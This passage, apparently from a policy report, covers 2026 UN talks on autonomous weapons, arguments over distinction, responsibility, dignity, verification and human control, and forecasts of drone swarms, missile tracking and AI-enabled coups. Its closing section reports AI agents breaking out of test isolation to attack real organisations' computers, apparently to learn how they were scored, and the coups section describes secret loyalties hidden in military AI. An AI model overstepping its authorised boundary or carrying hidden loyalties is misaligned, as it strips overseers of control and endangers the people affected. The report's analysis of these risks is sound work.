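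In den Bosch deleted a paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. He explained this on 3 September, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria regretted the deletion because the paragraph dealt with manufacturing. The December draft included a paragraph on that subject, under which states would be asked not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law.

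The remaining text restricts armies very little beyond existing law. Türkiye, which makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that the text creates no new obligations and does not require constant direct human control. The agreed definition is still an achievement. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, had named the definition and human control as the main disagreements and thought the experts might not reach consensus.

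### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcribes a preparatory meeting, held a week after the experts had finished, at which governments set out what they wanted next. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. The United States wanted several more years of legal and technical work. Austria answered that another round of discussion would not settle what the last one had left open.

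The table also includes proposals that some of them made later in the autumn, as reported in *UN to debate rules for 'killer robots'* (AFP, in The Times of Israel), *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* (Excélsior) and a publication by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026).

| | Binding rules | Next step it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Against | More expert discussion, with each state choosing its own forms of control |
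| United States | Against | Five years of work on a non-binding instrument |
| Austria, Brazil, Mexico and others | For | Negotiations on a treaty at once |
| Red Cross | For | A treaty negotiated in 2027 |
| China | For, "when conditions have matured" | A mandate that everyone can accept |
| India | Undecided | More time for deliberation, without stigmatising the technology |

The Red Cross has a special role in the laws of war, and its proposal is more specific than most. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict well enough, and all those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A house where fighters are hiding is military only because of how they use it, so an autonomous weapon would not be allowed to select it as a target.

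On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. In November 2023, the committee had passed an earlier resolution by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Computer Weekly's *UN disarmament body calls for global action on autonomous weapons* (2023). That resolution mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect governments' opinions, so support held steady while the request became much stronger.

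The resolution that received 163 votes called for an instrument, which need not be a treaty, so the governments that voted for it do not necessarily all want one. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favor of a treaty at the Review Conference three weeks later, according to the Turkish news outlet Anews.

When the conference opened on 16 November, Russia refused to accept the agenda unless observers spoke only at the end. No other state supported Russia's demand, according to a report by the German agency DPA relayed in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Excélsior had reported beforehand that Russia wanted to keep the European Union from denouncing the war in Ukraine.

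Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, the Associated Press reports in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

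The experts will meet again in 2027 and 2028, when they are to recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The two-year period is a compromise between the five years the United States had proposed and the one year campaigners wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are accurate, because the experts can still recommend a binding protocol in 2028, but the states that refused a treaty mandate in 2026 can refuse the protocol under the same consensus rule.

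Supporters could get around that rule by negotiating in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, or among themselves, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would bind only the states that joined it. South Africa wants negotiations but warned that moving them out of the CCW would create rival talks and deepen the divisions.

### Whether a machine can apply the laws of war

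States that oppose a treaty say that existing law is enough. Many of their critics answer that autonomous weapons cannot comply with that law. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker may target only fighters and military objects (the rule of distinction), and may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage (the rule of proportionality).
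2. Applying these rules takes an understanding of the situation, including what people intend and what the attack is meant to achieve.
3. Machines do not have that understanding.
4. Nobody can therefore lawfully leave the choice of targets to a machine.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier looking for someone to surrender to, and all three can look alike on camera. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told the American broadcaster NPR that the systems she had seen could not understand context as people do, which made the risk of misidentification "incredibly high".

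Proportionality is even harder to judge. Suppose three civilians are standing beside a military truck. Destroying the truck may be lawful if it carries the ammunition for an attack planned for that night, but probably not if it carries laundry. Software might estimate how many civilians would die, but the value of the truck depends on plans and intelligence that an image of the scene doesn't show.

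Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, replies that robots should be compared with real soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot need not shoot first to save its own life and does not take revenge for dead friends. He cites a 2006 Army survey of American troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that they should treat all non-combatants with dignity and respect, and about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He did not claim that such a robot existed, and he later supported a moratorium until robots could do at least as well as people.

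His reply works against critics who demand perfection from machines and not from soldiers. But the alternative to an autonomous drone is often a pilot several kilometres away, who also has no need to shoot first. Remote pilots can still break the law. Ukrainian civilians told NPR that they felt "hunted" by drones while shopping, and people were flying those drones. A governor program might block such attacks, but an army that wanted to attack civilians could leave the program out, and would no longer need a willing pilot.

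Another reply is legal and does not depend on how capable machines become. The December draft states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines". The law requires the officer who fires a mortar shell, not the shell itself, to judge whether the attack is proportionate. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon could make the same judgment if enough were known in advance about the likely targets and the civilians nearby. The proportionality argument would then rule out only attacks whose effects the officer cannot foresee. That is still a serious restriction, because users of these weapons probably will not know who or what they will hit, as the ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* warns.

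### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow shifted the debate from what the machine can do to who is responsible for what it does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He imagines an autonomous weapon bombing soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and considers three candidates for the blame.

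The programmers may have warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong people, and they could not predict what it would do after learning from experience. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose this target, and could not have known that the machine would. The machine chose the target, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it would mean nothing. Sparrow concludes that if none of them can fairly be blamed, it is wrong to use the weapon. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who acts too independently for the commander to control completely but is too young to bear the blame.

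The usual answer is command responsibility, the doctrine that military commanders are criminally liable for their troops' war crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. It does not fit exactly, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. The underlying idea, that someone who sends out a dangerous thing has a duty to find out what it is likely to do, applies more easily. Marcus Schulzke (2013) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* that officers along the chain of command can share the blame, since those at several levels decide where and how the weapon operates.

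If an army launches 1,000 munitions, each with a 1% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, its commander should expect about ten such attacks. The chance of none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so the commander cannot claim to be surprised when some occur. Nobody could have predicted which vehicles the munitions would hit, but whoever accepted the 1% risk is responsible for that decision.

This answers Sparrow's moral argument better than it solves the legal problem. Criminal courts usually require intent, or at least conscious disregard of a serious risk, and a commander who believed a test report's risk estimate of 0.01% might have neither. The state would still owe compensation for unlawful attacks by its forces, but perhaps no one would go to prison.

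People can escape blame for reasons unrelated to autonomy. After the Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, Central Command decided not to punish anyone. Sparrow could answer that somebody could fairly have been blamed in that case and that the Army chose not to do so. With a machine that learned its behaviour, there might be nobody who could fairly be blamed. The strength of his argument therefore depends on how unpredictable the weapon is, so it is weak against a missile that homes in on radars but strong against a system that keeps learning in the field. Limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings would have dealt with part of this problem, but France listed them among the points that still needed work after September 2026.

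### Killing and dignity

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, would object to autonomous weapons even if they made fewer mistakes than soldiers do and a named officer answered for each one. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), he argues that taking a life is legitimate only if a person has considered the reasons for and against it, much as a court may not condemn someone without a hearing. Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, raised a similar concern in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council and developed it in later articles. He wrote that a person whom an algorithm selects has become a set of data points and cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is about to kill them.

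On this view, a soldier killed by a machine is wronged even if the attack is lawful and accurate. Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, replied in 2016 that the victims of ordinary weapons are no better off. A bomber crew does not weigh the life of each person in a factory, and nobody can plead with an artillery shell or a landmine.

Defenders of the dignity argument can accept part of this. A gun crew's commander has at least decided to attack this place, for reasons that exist now. Nobody makes that decision when a mine goes off, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines, although mainly because they kill so many civilians. The dignity argument then applies to any weapon that leaves the decision to kill a person to a mechanism, however simple, which makes it harder to explain what is special about AI.

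The harder problem for the dignity argument is that rejecting the machines may mean more civilian deaths. If soldiers clearing a town would kill 100 civilians by mistake and machines would kill 60, somebody who rejects the machines for the sake of dignity has to justify 40 more deaths. Those 40 people might have preferred to survive, even at some loss of dignity. One can answer that rights should not be traded in this way, or that no army could know the figures beforehand. The second answer is easier to defend, but it returns to the argument about reliability.

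The argument from dignity supports the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people better than it supports a ban on all autonomous weapons. Shooting down an incoming missile, for instance, doesn't treat anyone as a data point. Most military targets fall somewhere between people and missiles. A truck is an object, but it usually has a driver.

### Whether anyone could verify a ban

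Governments that accept all three arguments may still refuse a treaty because they expect their enemies to cheat. An army could change a drone's software after inspectors left, and outsiders usually cannot tell an autonomous strike from a piloted one. If cheating is easy and useful, a ban would disarm only the states that obeyed it.

Supporters point to bans that states adopted without inspectors. In 1995 the CCW's parties prohibited lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and no army is known to have done so since. The landmine treaty of 1997 relies mainly on states to report on their own compliance, and its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines. It also influenced some states that never joined, such as the United States, which used almost no anti-personnel mines after 1991.

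These precedents show that a ban can work without inspectors when armies can do without the weapon, but they are less encouraging when an army thinks it needs the weapon. In 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the treaty banning them because they feared a Russian attack. Autonomy is far more useful than a blinding laser, especially when the enemy is jamming radio links.

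Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record its video, its sensor data and every human command. The army would keep the record secret but immediately deposit a "hash" of it with an international body. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if even one character of the file changes. If someone later accused the army of an autonomous attack, the army could show investigators the record, and they could recalculate the hash to check that nobody had altered the record.

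The method would prove that the record was old, but not that it was true when the army made it. An army could also fail to register an attack, so investigators would need independent evidence that a strike had taken place. The proposal would still help an honest government clear itself, which it can hardly do now. Cheating would also take more work, because a cheat would have to forge a plausible record within minutes of every strike.

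### What makes control meaningful

Much of the debate is about how much a person must do. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and delegations took it up when the talks began the next year. The group argued from two cases that it expected most people to reject. One is a weapon that operates with no human control. The other is a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them to, without understanding why. The group included the word "meaningful" to rule out the second case, which resembles the 20-second approvals in Gaza.

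The phrase "meaningful human control" implied that some kinds of control were not enough, but it did not define what would be. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, tried to define it. The paper builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. It sets two conditions for meaningful human control.

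One condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people who designed and sent it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the commander would have called off an attack on seeing a school bus, the system must also hold back when one is present. The "system" includes people and procedures as well as the machine, so an observer who can stop the attack counts as part of it.

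The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what it can do and that they are morally responsible for its effects. A general who knows nothing about the software does not qualify, nor does an engineer who thinks the consequences are the army's responsibility.

This account separates control from being in the loop. A weapon may fail both conditions even if an officer approves every target, and it could meet them with nobody watching. The account's weakness is that tracking comes in degrees. No weapon responds to every reason a decent commander might have, and the two philosophers do not say how many it can miss and still count as under human control.

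Russia is right that international law does not define meaningful human control, but this objection is weaker than it seems. Russia accepts the rule of proportionality, even though the law sets no number for "excessive" civilian harm. Lawyers and courts have had decades to work out what proportionality means in practice. They could do the same for meaningful human control, but only if states adopted the standard first.

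The United States objects to the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the talks, it argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise hardly any judgement, for example by approving strikes by reflex. The paper added that automation could help a weapon carry out its commander's intentions more accurately. The United States therefore prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", the wording of its own directive. The argument about reflexes is sound, and Article 36 had made nearly the same point, but it supports a demanding standard for judgement, which the word "appropriate" does not set.

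Russia and the United States also have a simpler motive for resisting a shared standard, which would give other states grounds to call a particular weapon unlawful. The Associated Press says both countries want fewer limits on developing autonomous weapons.

Their resistance has affected the wording. The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", without the word "meaningful". The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a September 2026 side event about "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The final text has "control and human judgment". In that order, "human" need not apply to "control", so a state might argue that a limit built into the software is enough control. Italy's delegate said that under the agreed text people can exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly", which makes that argument easier.

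### One munition, one hour

Suppose an officer sends a loitering munition, a circling attack drone like the Harpy, to a 5-by-5-kilometre square for one hour. It may attack once. Jamming has cut the radio link, so nobody can call it back. If it finds nothing, it lands and disarms itself.

In one version of the mission, the weapon looks for an air-defence radar's signals in a desert that the officer's scouts have watched for days. In the other, it uses a camera to look for military trucks on a road that civilians also drive on. The standards lead to different conclusions.

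| Standard | Radar in the desert | Trucks on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' definition of September 2026 | Autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon |
| Limits in the December 2025 draft | Probably met | Met for time, area and number of attacks, but the effects are hard to anticipate |
| Red Cross proposal | Allowed if predictable | Doubtful, because the effects may be too unpredictable |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Under control if the officer understands the weapon | Not under control unless the software notices reasons to stop |
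| American directive | Allowed after senior review, with "appropriate" judgement | The same |
| Russian position | The state decides | The state decides |

The time limit matters more on the road than in the desert. Suppose a scout drone shows no civilian vehicles in the square at launch, and that on average three an hour drive in at random. The chance that none has arrived after t hours is

P(no civilian vehicles) = e^(−3t)

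The chance that the road is still clear is about 61% after ten minutes and about 5% after the full hour, so the officer's information from launch is almost certainly out of date by the end. Most of the new arrivals would be unharmed, because the software would have to mistake one for a military truck or attack a truck beside it. But the officer's judgement that the road was clear covers only the first few minutes. After that, the decision depends on how well the software tells one vehicle from another.

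Shortening the mission to ten minutes would restore some of that judgement, and so would a working radio link, if somebody had time to look at the picture. A smaller square might also help, if the officer could choose a stretch of road with no junctions. These changes reduce the number of things that can happen that the officer has not anticipated, without making the munition any more intelligent.

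Even in the desert mission, meaningful control depends on what the officer knows. If the scouts had seen a field hospital next to the radar and nobody had told the officer, the munition would still attack as instructed, in the right place and within the hour. The officer would have had no meaningful control over whether the patients lived.

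## Three forecast capabilities: mass drone swarms, tracking of hidden missiles, and forces without soldiers

An officer who sends one munition to a known area for an hour can judge the risk beforehand. Some researchers expect machines to do much more, with far fewer people in charge. They forecast swarms of cheap drones that could kill thousands of people in one attack, AI systems that could find the missiles a state hides for retaliation, and armies with hardly any soldiers. By late 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated any of these at full scale.

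### Drones as weapons of mass destruction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, created *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film about tiny drones that recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. He told Crowder (2017), in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview, that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". An army needs 10,000 soldiers to fire 10,000 rifles at once, and a piloted drone needs its pilot's attention until it hits something. The Future of Life Institute's *10 reasons why autonomous weapons must be stopped* argues that if drones find their own victims, the harm depends on how many drones the attacker has.

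Zachary Kallenborn, the drone specialist who commented on the Kargu-2, applies the label "weapon of mass destruction" more narrowly, only to swarms that are both armed and fully autonomous (*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, 2020). Such swarms can be made large enough to pass any threshold for mass casualties, and he thought software would not reliably tell civilians from fighters in the near future. Size also makes autonomy more likely, because nobody could find enough operators to approve each attack by tens of thousands of drones. The label could also have legal effects. The Seabed Treaty, for example, covers "other weapons of mass destruction" as well as nuclear ones, but does not define them.

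The drones in Kallenborn's swarms exchange information and adjust to one another. This lets them divide up targets, but defenders can jam the radio link they use. Russell's argument holds even without this communication, because a hundred thousand drones operating independently would still be a weapon of mass destruction if each could find a person to attack.

Suppose an attacker buys 100,000 autonomous drones at $500 each, for a total of $50 million. Each carries a few dozen grams of explosive, enough to kill one person at close range. If 80% reach the target area, half of those find somebody, and half of those attacks are fatal, then

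deaths = 100,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20,000

If pilots had to fly the same drones and each could make three attacks an hour, the attacker would need about 33,000 pilots to finish within an hour.

If the city had 50 anti-aircraft guns, each shooting down a drone every five seconds for ten minutes, they would destroy 6,000 drones, but deaths would fall only to 18,800. Sheltering indoors would save more people. If enough people got inside that only 5% of the arriving drones found somebody, instead of 50%, about 2,000 people would die. That would require a warning, which people in a crowded square might not get.

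Kallenborn points out that many more defences exist against drones than against nuclear weapons, including jammers, nets and microwave beams that can disable electronics. One inventory listed 537 systems for stopping aerial drones. Russell also expected countermeasures, such as electromagnetic weapons or clouds of defensive drones. But he answered "I feel like we don't want to find out" when asked in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* whether anything would stop millions of drones.

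Transport would be another difficulty. The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* (2022) states that a million autonomous weapons could fit in one shipping container. A large container holds about 67 cubic metres, so each weapon would have to fit in a cube about four centimetres wide. Drones that small would need special low-power chips. In 2022 a drone that could carry the necessary computer was about 50 centimetres across. If each drone measured 50 by 50 by 15 centimetres, the container would hold about 1,800, and the attacker in the example would need 56 containers. Someone would also have to charge and arm all the drones close to the city without attracting attention. Smaller drones would be easier to hide, but they have less room for batteries and explosives, and wind affects them more.

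The largest military swarms shown so far are about a thousand times smaller than the one in the example. In 2017 the US Defense Department tested 103 unarmed drones that made decisions collectively. In March 2026 Chinese state television showed Atlas, a system whose command vehicle can reportedly direct up to 96 drones. In the broadcast, the system picks out an enemy command vehicle from three similar-looking targets and attacks it. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* cautions that nobody has independently verified the claims about Atlas.

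Other recent tests were even smaller. The Russian state company Rostec says one operator controlled ten loitering munitions, which attacked together after the operator confirmed the target, according to Soha's *Rostec thử nghiệm công nghệ cho phép 10 drone tấn công*. Mediafax's *Noul război* reports that the British Army tested groups of eight drones. In a test by the company Auterion in Florida, one operator sent three armed drones against three separate targets, according to Kiến Thức's *Auterion thử nghiệm bầy đàn drone Skynode tấn công đa mục tiêu*. The operator chose the targets, and the software handled navigation, formation and the final approach.

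Civilian light shows have used more than 3,000 drones, but a central computer controls them and nobody is trying to shoot them down. Even the Chinese company behind Atlas warned in September 2026 that looking impressive is not the same as being effective in combat, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026).

Manufacturing is less of an obstacle, since Ukraine reportedly planned to build eight million drones in 2026. But Kallenborn, in *Swarming Drones*, stresses that swarms need a strong industrial base, so states are more likely than terrorist groups to attack with them. Breaking Defense says that automating tanks and other large weapons would not make them small or cheap enough to stockpile in secret. This does not contradict Russell, whose concern is small drones.

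Russell is right that the number of pilots does not limit autonomous drones. A state could plausibly build a swarm able to kill thousands of unprotected people, but it would not be equivalent to a nuclear arsenal. Even closed doors would stop many small drones, whereas a city can do very little against a nuclear warhead. Kallenborn therefore considers swarms an unreliable strategic deterrent.

People would still decide where and when to launch the drones, but the drones would choose whom to attack. If an army used the drones in the example against soldiers in a town, and they chose a civilian in 5% of their 40,000 attacks, they would attack 2,000 civilians. Kallenborn also warns that a state could use such drones for genocide, having them select people by visible ethnic features.

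### Tracking mobile missiles and submarines

Drone swarms are unlikely to replace nuclear deterrence, but better tracking of hidden missiles could weaken it. To keep a second-strike capability, states protect some missiles in hardened silos and hide others on trucks and submarines. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that technology was undermining both methods. The abstract of a talk with the same title attributes this to more accurate weapons, which threaten silos, and better remote sensing, which threatens hidden missiles.

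To destroy missiles carried on trucks, an attacker needs frequent images, software that recognises the launchers, and a weapon that arrives before they move. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) examines the claim that satellites passing every 24 minutes, together with drones and other aircraft, could track launchers in real time. It expresses doubt that this would work against crews using concealment and deception.

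If a truck drives at speed v and was last seen t hours ago, it could be anywhere within a circle of area π(vt)². At 40 kilometres an hour, the search area is about 5,000 square kilometres after one hour and 20,000 after two.

| Time since the last sighting | Farthest the truck can be | Area of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.7 km | 1.4 km² |
| 10 minutes | 6.7 km | 140 km² |
| 24 minutes | 16 km | 800 km² |

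Roads and terrain would rule out much of that area. But the truck can keep moving while the attacker's missile is in flight, covering up to 20 kilometres in half an hour, so the attacker would need to keep tracking the truck and correct the missile's course.

AI could help most with searching the huge number of images. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and a million other large trucks, and software detects 95% of the launchers but wrongly flags one ordinary truck in 1,000. It would flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 other trucks, so only about 9% of the flagged vehicles would be launchers. Following each vehicle back to its base could rule out many of the false alarms, but that requires almost continuous coverage. The defender could also use decoys to cause more false alarms.

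Submarines are harder to find. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how software might locate them by combining faint clues from thousands of sensors. These clues could include underwater sounds, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, and slight surface wakes that radar satellites can detect. Underwater drones could then follow each submarine.

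Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also proposes satellites that shine lasers into the sea and could detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Seawater absorbs and scatters light as well as radio waves. Ignoring other losses, the share of the light that survives the trip down to depth z and back is

share = e^(−2z/L)

where L is the distance over which the light falls to 37% of its strength. In very clear ocean water L is about 50 metres, so about 0.03% survives the round trip to 200 metres. In coastal water, where L might be 10 metres, the share is about four billionths of a billionth. Diving from 200 to 300 metres in clear water would make the reflection another 55 times fainter.

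Sound travels much farther, but the sea is noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. Navies can jam sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as a decoy. Russia and China generally keep their missile submarines near home, where they can protect the boats and sabotage an enemy's sensors. Most underwater drones lack the endurance for a long pursuit. To follow a submarine travelling at 5 knots for 70 days, a drone would have to cover 8,400 nautical miles, and the submarine could speed up at any time.

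None of this guarantees that submarines will stay hidden. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. A similar advantage could return for a few years. Winter-Levy cited a recent paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But submarines can stay in service for about 40 years, so navies have to guess what sensors will be able to do in the 2060s.

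Even with good tracking, an attacker would have to destroy almost everything at once. If each weapon system has the same chance p of being found and destroyed, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n is pⁿ. An attacker with a 95% chance against each of ten submarines would have about a 60% chance of destroying them all. With a 99% chance against each of 100 mobile launchers, the chance of destroying them all would be about 37%. The chance of destroying every weapon in both groups would be about 22%. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, and *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that even a small chance of one weapon surviving could deter an attack.

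In practice the outcomes would not be independent, because the same software flaw might hide several submarines. The attacker's navy could test the system against its own submarines, but it could not confirm in advance that the system had found all of the enemy's. Lalwani asked whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. A president who had any doubt would have to consider the possible loss of several cities.

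Pimpale replies that missile defences could stop the few missiles that survived, and that AI might make such defences affordable. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses any spending race. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the leading state's costs tenfold by automating design, testing and paperwork, but that would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. Pimpale's example of an interceptor cheaper than the missile costs $100,000, which would require costs to fall a hundredfold.

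Even a tenfold cut in costs looks ambitious on Pimpale's own evidence, which comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies. At the company whose figures are more favourable to the argument, research and development made up about 48% of spending, administration 21% and production 31%. If AI cut the first two by 90% and halved the third, total costs would fall to 22% of their former level, and the interceptor would still cost $2.2 million. Pimpale argues that automation would also make the parts cheaper, since much of their price covers design and testing. But production costs would have to fall by 90%, rather than by half, to achieve a tenfold cut.

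The attacker would also need to put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, which a rival would notice. The rival could build more missiles and submarines, negotiate limits or sabotage the attacker's AI projects. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could leave too little time for such responses. Without such rapid progress, a reliable disarming strike is unlikely in the near future because it is difficult to find and destroy every weapon.

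A state might take dangerous steps long before its rival could carry out such a strike. If leaders believed the enemy could find their submarines, they might rely more on launch on warning or turn to a system more automated than Perimeter. Pimpale expects that fear of a rival's lead in AI will shorten decision times in this way. AI used only to search for missiles could therefore prompt a rival to automate its nuclear launch, even if the search would fail in a war.

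### Soldiers who can say no

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that machines could also reduce the number of people a leader needs to seize power by force. Until now, soldiers have had to occupy buildings, guard prisoners and perhaps shoot at crowds, while officials kept the state running. Any of them could refuse or warn somebody. If robots and software did this work, a leader would need to persuade only the few people who controlled the machines.

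They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly demand military systems that put his or her orders above the law. A developer could build a secret loyalty into the systems that testers fail to find. Or a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI and use it to plan the takeover. An army would not need to be fully robotic, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

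A plot with fewer people is safer for the plotters because it is less likely to be exposed. If, for illustration, each participant independently has a 1% chance of exposing a coup, one that needs 1,000 people has almost no chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten engineers and officers has about a 90% chance. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers watch what others do, and one refusal can therefore prompt more.

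In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. But when Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in May 1989, the Chinese leadership found other commanders, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. Leaders with a robotic force would not need to find willing commanders.

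Soldiers carry out most coups, so robots that reliably obeyed an elected government might make a coup harder for rebellious officers to organise. Robots might also commit fewer atrocities because, as Ronald Arkin argued, they do not kill out of anger or revenge. But these benefits concern soldiers who disobey a lawful government. The same obedience becomes dangerous when the government itself orders its forces to overturn an election or fire on a crowd.

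There is also no robotic army yet. Drone units still need people to launch, repair and arm their machines, and no available robot could police a hostile city by itself. As long as armies need these people, the people can refuse orders. But the risk will grow gradually, and a government could lose the protection of human refusal before anyone called its army robotic.

Designers could build in a substitute for soldiers' ability to refuse orders. Davidson and his co-authors want military AI to follow the law rather than any one person. They also want several institutions to share control of it and independent testers to check it for hidden loyalties. A robot might, for example, refuse to operate inside the country unless both the government and a court had approved. Such safeguards would have to distinguish unlawful orders from unusual but lawful ones, and a leader who controlled the programmers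 could remove them.

The American dispute with Anthropic shows that this might be hard to secure, because the appeals court counted Claude's refusals as evidence against the company. A military that treated every refusal by an AI as a defect would remove the only kind of refusal possible in a robotic force.

### Systems that exceed their instructions

The argument about coups assumes that machines do what their controllers want. But capable AI systems may pursue a task by means nobody authorised. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three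 real organisations during tests that were set up incorrectly.

These incidents are better evidence about AI systems that might one day plan cyberattacks or direct many weapons at once than about the software that steers a small drone towards a truck. The drone software cannot plan a break-in or send messages to other programs. Like the agents in these incidents, the more capable systems would have permission to do damage within a boundary, and they might find that crossing it helped them complete the task. If developers had trained such a system to maximise the number of targets destroyed, it might classify doubtful objects as targets.

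Tests are a poor guide to how often such behaviour would happen in a war. The companies had told the agents to hack, and a military could use narrower software, stricter limits on what it can reach and more checks on its actions. But OpenAI had also meant to isolate its agents. In a war, an enemy would be trying to deceive the system, and commanders might loosen the limits to act faster.

A coup leader who replaced doubtful soldiers with AI would also have to trust it with weapons while removing many of the people who could notice or stop a mistake. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, but it could then cut off their access to computers. An army might have no similar way to stop armed machines that had lost their radio link.
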